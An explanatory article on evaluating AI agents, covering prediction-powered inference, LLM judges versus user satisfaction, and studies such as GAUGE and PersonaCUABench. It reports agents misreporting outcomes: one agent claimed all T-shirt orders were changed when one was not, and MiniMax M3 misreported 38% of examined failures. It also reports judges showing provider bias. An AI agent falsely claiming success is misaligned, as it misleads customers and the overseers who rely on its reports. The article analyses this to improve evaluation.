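Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In the invented example below, the predictor scores 800 unrated conversations with each agent, and users rate 200 more.

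| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, 800 unrated conversations | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| Average prediction, 200 rated conversations | 4.02 | 3.88 |
| Average user rating, same 200 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Gap | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| Corrected average | 3.88 | 3.92 |

After the correction, A's lead of 0.10 becomes a deficit of 0.04. The correction replaces a hidden bias with uncertainty that the company can measure and reduce. If the gap for a single conversation has a standard deviation of 1 point, the correction alone has a standard error of √(2/200) = 0.10, so the company still doesn't know which agent is better. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 800 ratings per agent, and reducing it to 0.02 would take 5,000.

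The company has to calculate the gap separately for each agent. If it pooled the 400 ratings and subtracted the average gap of 0.05 from both agents' scores, A would still lead by 0.10. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same warning for judges that mark answers right or wrong. It advises researchers to justify using the same correction for several models and to report how much the judge's Youden's J differs between them. When two models are nearly tied, even a small leftover bias can make the worse one score higher.

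Predictions can also be given less weight when they are poor:

estimate = average human rating + λ × (average prediction, unrated − average prediction, rated)

Setting λ = 1 gives the correction above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human ratings. If the company has many unrated conversations and chooses the best λ, the confidence interval is √(1 − r²) times as wide as with human ratings alone, where r is the correlation between predictions and human ratings.

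| Correlation with human ratings | Interval narrower by | Equivalent saving in human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 4% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 13% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 40% | 64% |
| 0.90 | 56% | 81% |

A weak predictor therefore does no harm here, but it saves very little. The company also has to choose which conversations people rate without using earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume this, and develops a version for rankings where the models people compare next depend on earlier results.

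### A trial with users of a coding agent

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to OpenHands, an agent that writes and edits software. The researchers randomly assigned each new conversation to one version of the agent. After each piece of work, a prompt in the chat window let the user rate the agent from one to five stars. The study covered 36,000 sessions by 15,000 people, who rated 1,747 of the sessions (about 5%).

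They then trained predictors on 15 features of a session, including the user's mood, the number of messages, whether the agent had misunderstood the request, and whether the session's code had been pushed to the project's shared copy. The best predictor, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), had a correlation of 0.29 with users' ratings, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation in those ratings. Three LLM judges that read the whole session had correlations of 0.14 to 0.23. The judges also gave much lower ratings than users, whose average was 4.07 stars. Their ratings were off by 1.7 to 2.1 stars on average, compared with 1.0 for the forest.

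The table gives the measured differences in satisfaction, with 95% intervals. The two differences between models are slightly higher in the paper's main text, at 5.9% and 7.8%.

| Comparison | User ratings alone | Ratings and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 against Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| GPT-5 against Claude Sonnet 4 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
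| Showing users the agent's plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Changing how soon the agent condenses its memory | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

Chen and colleagues report that adding predictions narrowed the intervals by 39.5% on average and made the first and third differences significant. The average reduction is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.29, which should narrow the intervals by about 4%. The 61.5% reduction in the first comparison would need a correlation of 0.92. A simpler predictor with a correlation of 0.24 narrowed the intervals by 3% to 6%, close to what that correlation allows. One likely explanation for the larger reductions is that the forest had trained on many of the same rated sessions and partly memorised their ratings, which would make its errors on them smaller than on new sessions.

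If the intervals had narrowed by only 4%, neither the first nor the third difference would be significant. Users' preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 is the most reliable result, because it appears in the ratings alone. The researchers conclude that condensing memory sooner saves money without making users less satisfied, but the interval for satisfaction includes a difference larger than any they found between models.

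The correction also assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike. They were similar on most of the 15 features, but users who left ratings sent more messages. Random assignment doesn't fully solve this, because users decide whether to leave a rating after seeing the agent work. If people who give up early on a bad agent rarely rate it, neither the ratings nor the correction will reflect their frustration. In the rated sessions, GPT-5's users sent about 30% fewer messages than Claude Sonnet 4's, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that people were giving up.

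### Satisfied customers whose task had failed

Chen and colleagues wanted to know which agent users liked, but companies often want to know which agent does the job, and may assume they can infer this from satisfaction. *GAUGE*, from researchers at Amazon, tests that assumption. Many teams let candidate agents talk to simulated customers, have an LLM judge score the conversations, and release the agent with the higher score. The researchers ran the same kind of evaluation on 25 agents, built on models from six providers, in about 3,700 conversations with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. They used a mostly automatic check, based on the final state of the database, to determine whether each agent had done its task.

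The first check on the judges was the usual comparison with human ratings. Three annotators each rated the same 150 transcripts from 1 to 7, and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.85. The two LLM judges of satisfaction correlated with the human ratings at 0.846 and 0.827, so by this test they did about as well as a person.

The panel gave 40 of the conversations an average satisfaction rating of 5 or more. The agent had failed the customer's task in 23 of these (57.5%), almost the same rate as in the whole sample (86 of 150, or 57.3%). A high satisfaction rating therefore didn't help predict whether the task had succeeded. The correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15, with a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.01, which rules out a useful positive correlation in this sample. Ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return were no better at predicting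 success.

In one of these conversations, a customer asked the shop to change all his pending T-shirt orders to purple. The agent listed the options, made changes and reported that everything had gone through, but one order was still unchanged. The panel gave the conversation 5.5, and both LLM judges gave it 7.

The annotators could hardly have caught this, because they saw only the messages between the customer and the agent. Their instructions were to rate how the service felt, with a reminder that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. The study therefore shows that a pleasant conversation is poor evidence of success, and a satisfaction predictor also has only the conversation to judge from. The study doesn't show how customers would rate the agent after finding a T-shirt in the wrong colour.

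The 150 transcripts also appear to come from a separate experiment with twelve versions of one model. The researchers had deliberately impaired four of these versions, for example by cutting conversations short. The panel's average satisfaction score was about 4.2 for the eight working versions and 3.4 for the impaired ones. Average satisfaction therefore helped separate working versions from impaired ones, although one impaired version scored higher than all but one of the working versions.

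### How well the judges ranked 25 agents

The researchers used two kinds of LLM judge for the 25 agents. One rated how the conversation felt from an ordinary shopper's point of view, using only the spoken turns. The other rated it from a supervisor's point of view, giving priority to company policy and solving the problem. It also used the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls (the commands the agent sent to the shop's systems). Only the first is strictly a satisfaction predictor. The satisfaction-only judge's correlation in the third row comes from the published averages for each agent.

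| | Satisfaction-only judge | Judge that saw tool calls and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among conversations it approved (40.2% of all conversations failed) | 32.7% | 20.0% |
| Chance of scoring a success above a failure | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between its ranking of agents and their task success | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Picked the worse agent when success rates differed by 10 points or more | 10% | 1% |
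| Picked the worse agent when they differed by less than 10 points | 30% | 31% |

The satisfaction-only judge did no better than guessing at distinguishing successful conversations from failed ones, but it ranked the agents fairly well. The agents' success rates ranged from 28% to 87%, and the stronger models tended to be more pleasant as well as more successful. Averaging over many conversations made that pattern visible. A company could use almost any sensible score to choose between a very weak model and a very strong one.

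Most companies choose between agents whose success rates are closer than that. When the rates differed by less than 10 points, the better-informed judge picked the worse agent in 27 of 87 pairs (31%). Guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval runs from 12% to 50%, so the judge may have been little better than guessing. Seeing the tool calls gave it no advantage on these pairs.

Some of the 31% probably comes from noise in the measured success rates. Each rate has a standard error of about 3 or 4 points, so the database check may itself misorder two agents that are 5 points apart. Either way, a company can't rely on the judge's score to choose between agents this close. Averaging four judges gave the same 27 mistakes, because the judges tended to be wrong on the same pairs. The only thing that helped was making no choice when the gap in scores was within its own noise. The judge then ranked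 between a third and a half of the close pairs and got about 15% of those it ranked wrong.

A judge can also be biased towards one agent's style. Relative to GPT-5.5's scores, Claude Opus 4.8 favoured agents built on Claude models over other agents by 0.75 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers call this self-preference, but the figure comes from comparing two judges, so it could equally mean that GPT-5.5 marked Claude agents down. The rankings suggest that it did. The two agents with the highest task success rates both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but the Claude judge ranked them fourth and sixth, and GPT-5.5 ranked them eighth and ninth. Both judges gave their top three places to OpenAI's agents, which ranked third, seventh and ninth on task success.

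Whichever judge is biased, 0.75 points is 15 times the standard error in the example with 800 conversations. The bias hardly changed the overall ranking because the agents were so different, but it could easily determine which of two similar agents from different providers scores higher, or raise an agent's score above a fixed threshold for release.

Other limits of the study are its synthetic tasks, its use of language models to play the customers, and its panel of only three people. The ranking was almost as accurate, at 0.93, when a different model played the customers, but nobody has repeated the test with live customers. In a second set of conversations, people worked through maths problems with an AI tutor. They rated 31 of these conversations 8 or more out of 10, and 12 of those 31 had a wrong answer. One person gave 10 out of 10 to a tutor that answered 165 instead of 330.

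The problem remains when a judge rates whether the agent reached its goal instead of how the conversation felt. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) compared ratings of goal achievement with verified outcomes for 13 models. Of the conversations rated 8 or higher for goal achievement, 36% failed verification. The failure rate was 17% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 70% for Qwen3-8B, so a high rating was much less reliable for some agents than for others.

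### Why satisfaction still matters

Satisfaction is still useful because companies also care how customers feel, and an agent can complete a task but serve the customer badly. *GAUGE* treats satisfaction and task success as separate goals that each need their own measure.

Several studies have found that users can be dissatisfied even when the agent completes the task. In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users with a personal profile rated 26% of fully completed tasks 3 out of 5 or lower. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), simulated customers who doubted themselves had the highest average score for task completion (79 out of 100) but the lowest for having their needs met (37). These customers wanted the assistant to check a fact against their account, but it could complete the task without checking.

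Real users also reward things that a task check leaves out. On tasks where Gan and colleagues could verify each step, the seven voice agents' average progress correlated at 0.87 with average satisfaction, though with so few agents the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.98. One agent completed 56% of the steps and another only 37%, yet users rated the first slightly lower, at 3.5 against 3.7 out of 6. The difference in ratings could be chance, but many users complained that the first agent's voice kept changing or that the sound broke up, and a company that looked only at completed steps would have missed those problems.

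Measuring only satisfaction is risky for a company because an agent can raise it by sounding successful. In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users rated failed attempts 3.47 on average when the agent misreported the outcome and 3.13 when it was accurate, excluding attempts the agent stopped at the user's request. On tasks that involved taking an action, such as sending or booking something, MiniMax M3 misreported 38% of the failures that the researchers examined, and Claude Opus 5.5 misreported 6%. If misreporting causes the whole difference in ratings, it would give MiniMax M3 an advantage of about 0.1 points on failed tasks. Better human ratings wouldn't correct this if the raters had read the same false reports.

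The danger grows if a team tunes its agent for higher predicted satisfaction, because changes that make the agent sound more reassuring will raise the score whether or not more customers get what they came for. *GAUGE* therefore advises against releasing an agent based on satisfaction alone and recommends pairing the score with a check of the outcome. It also suggests setting release thresholds with a judge from a different provider than the agent's. Its results suggest using judges from more than one provider, since a rival provider's judge can be biased too.

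Outcome checks cost more than an LLM judge, so the researchers propose running them when something important changes, such as the judge, the simulated customers or the set of candidate agents, or when two candidates are close. Between those checks, a company can record for free whether each conversation reached its end. That record caught the crippled agents well, but only 3.5% of the 25 agents' 1,485 failures were conversations that broke off. The rest ended normally, so finding them requires looking at what the agent did.

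A company could run a non-inferiority test on task completion, then choose by satisfaction among the agents that pass. For the refund agent, it would measure completion from the shop's payment records and satisfaction from customer ratings collected after the refund was due.
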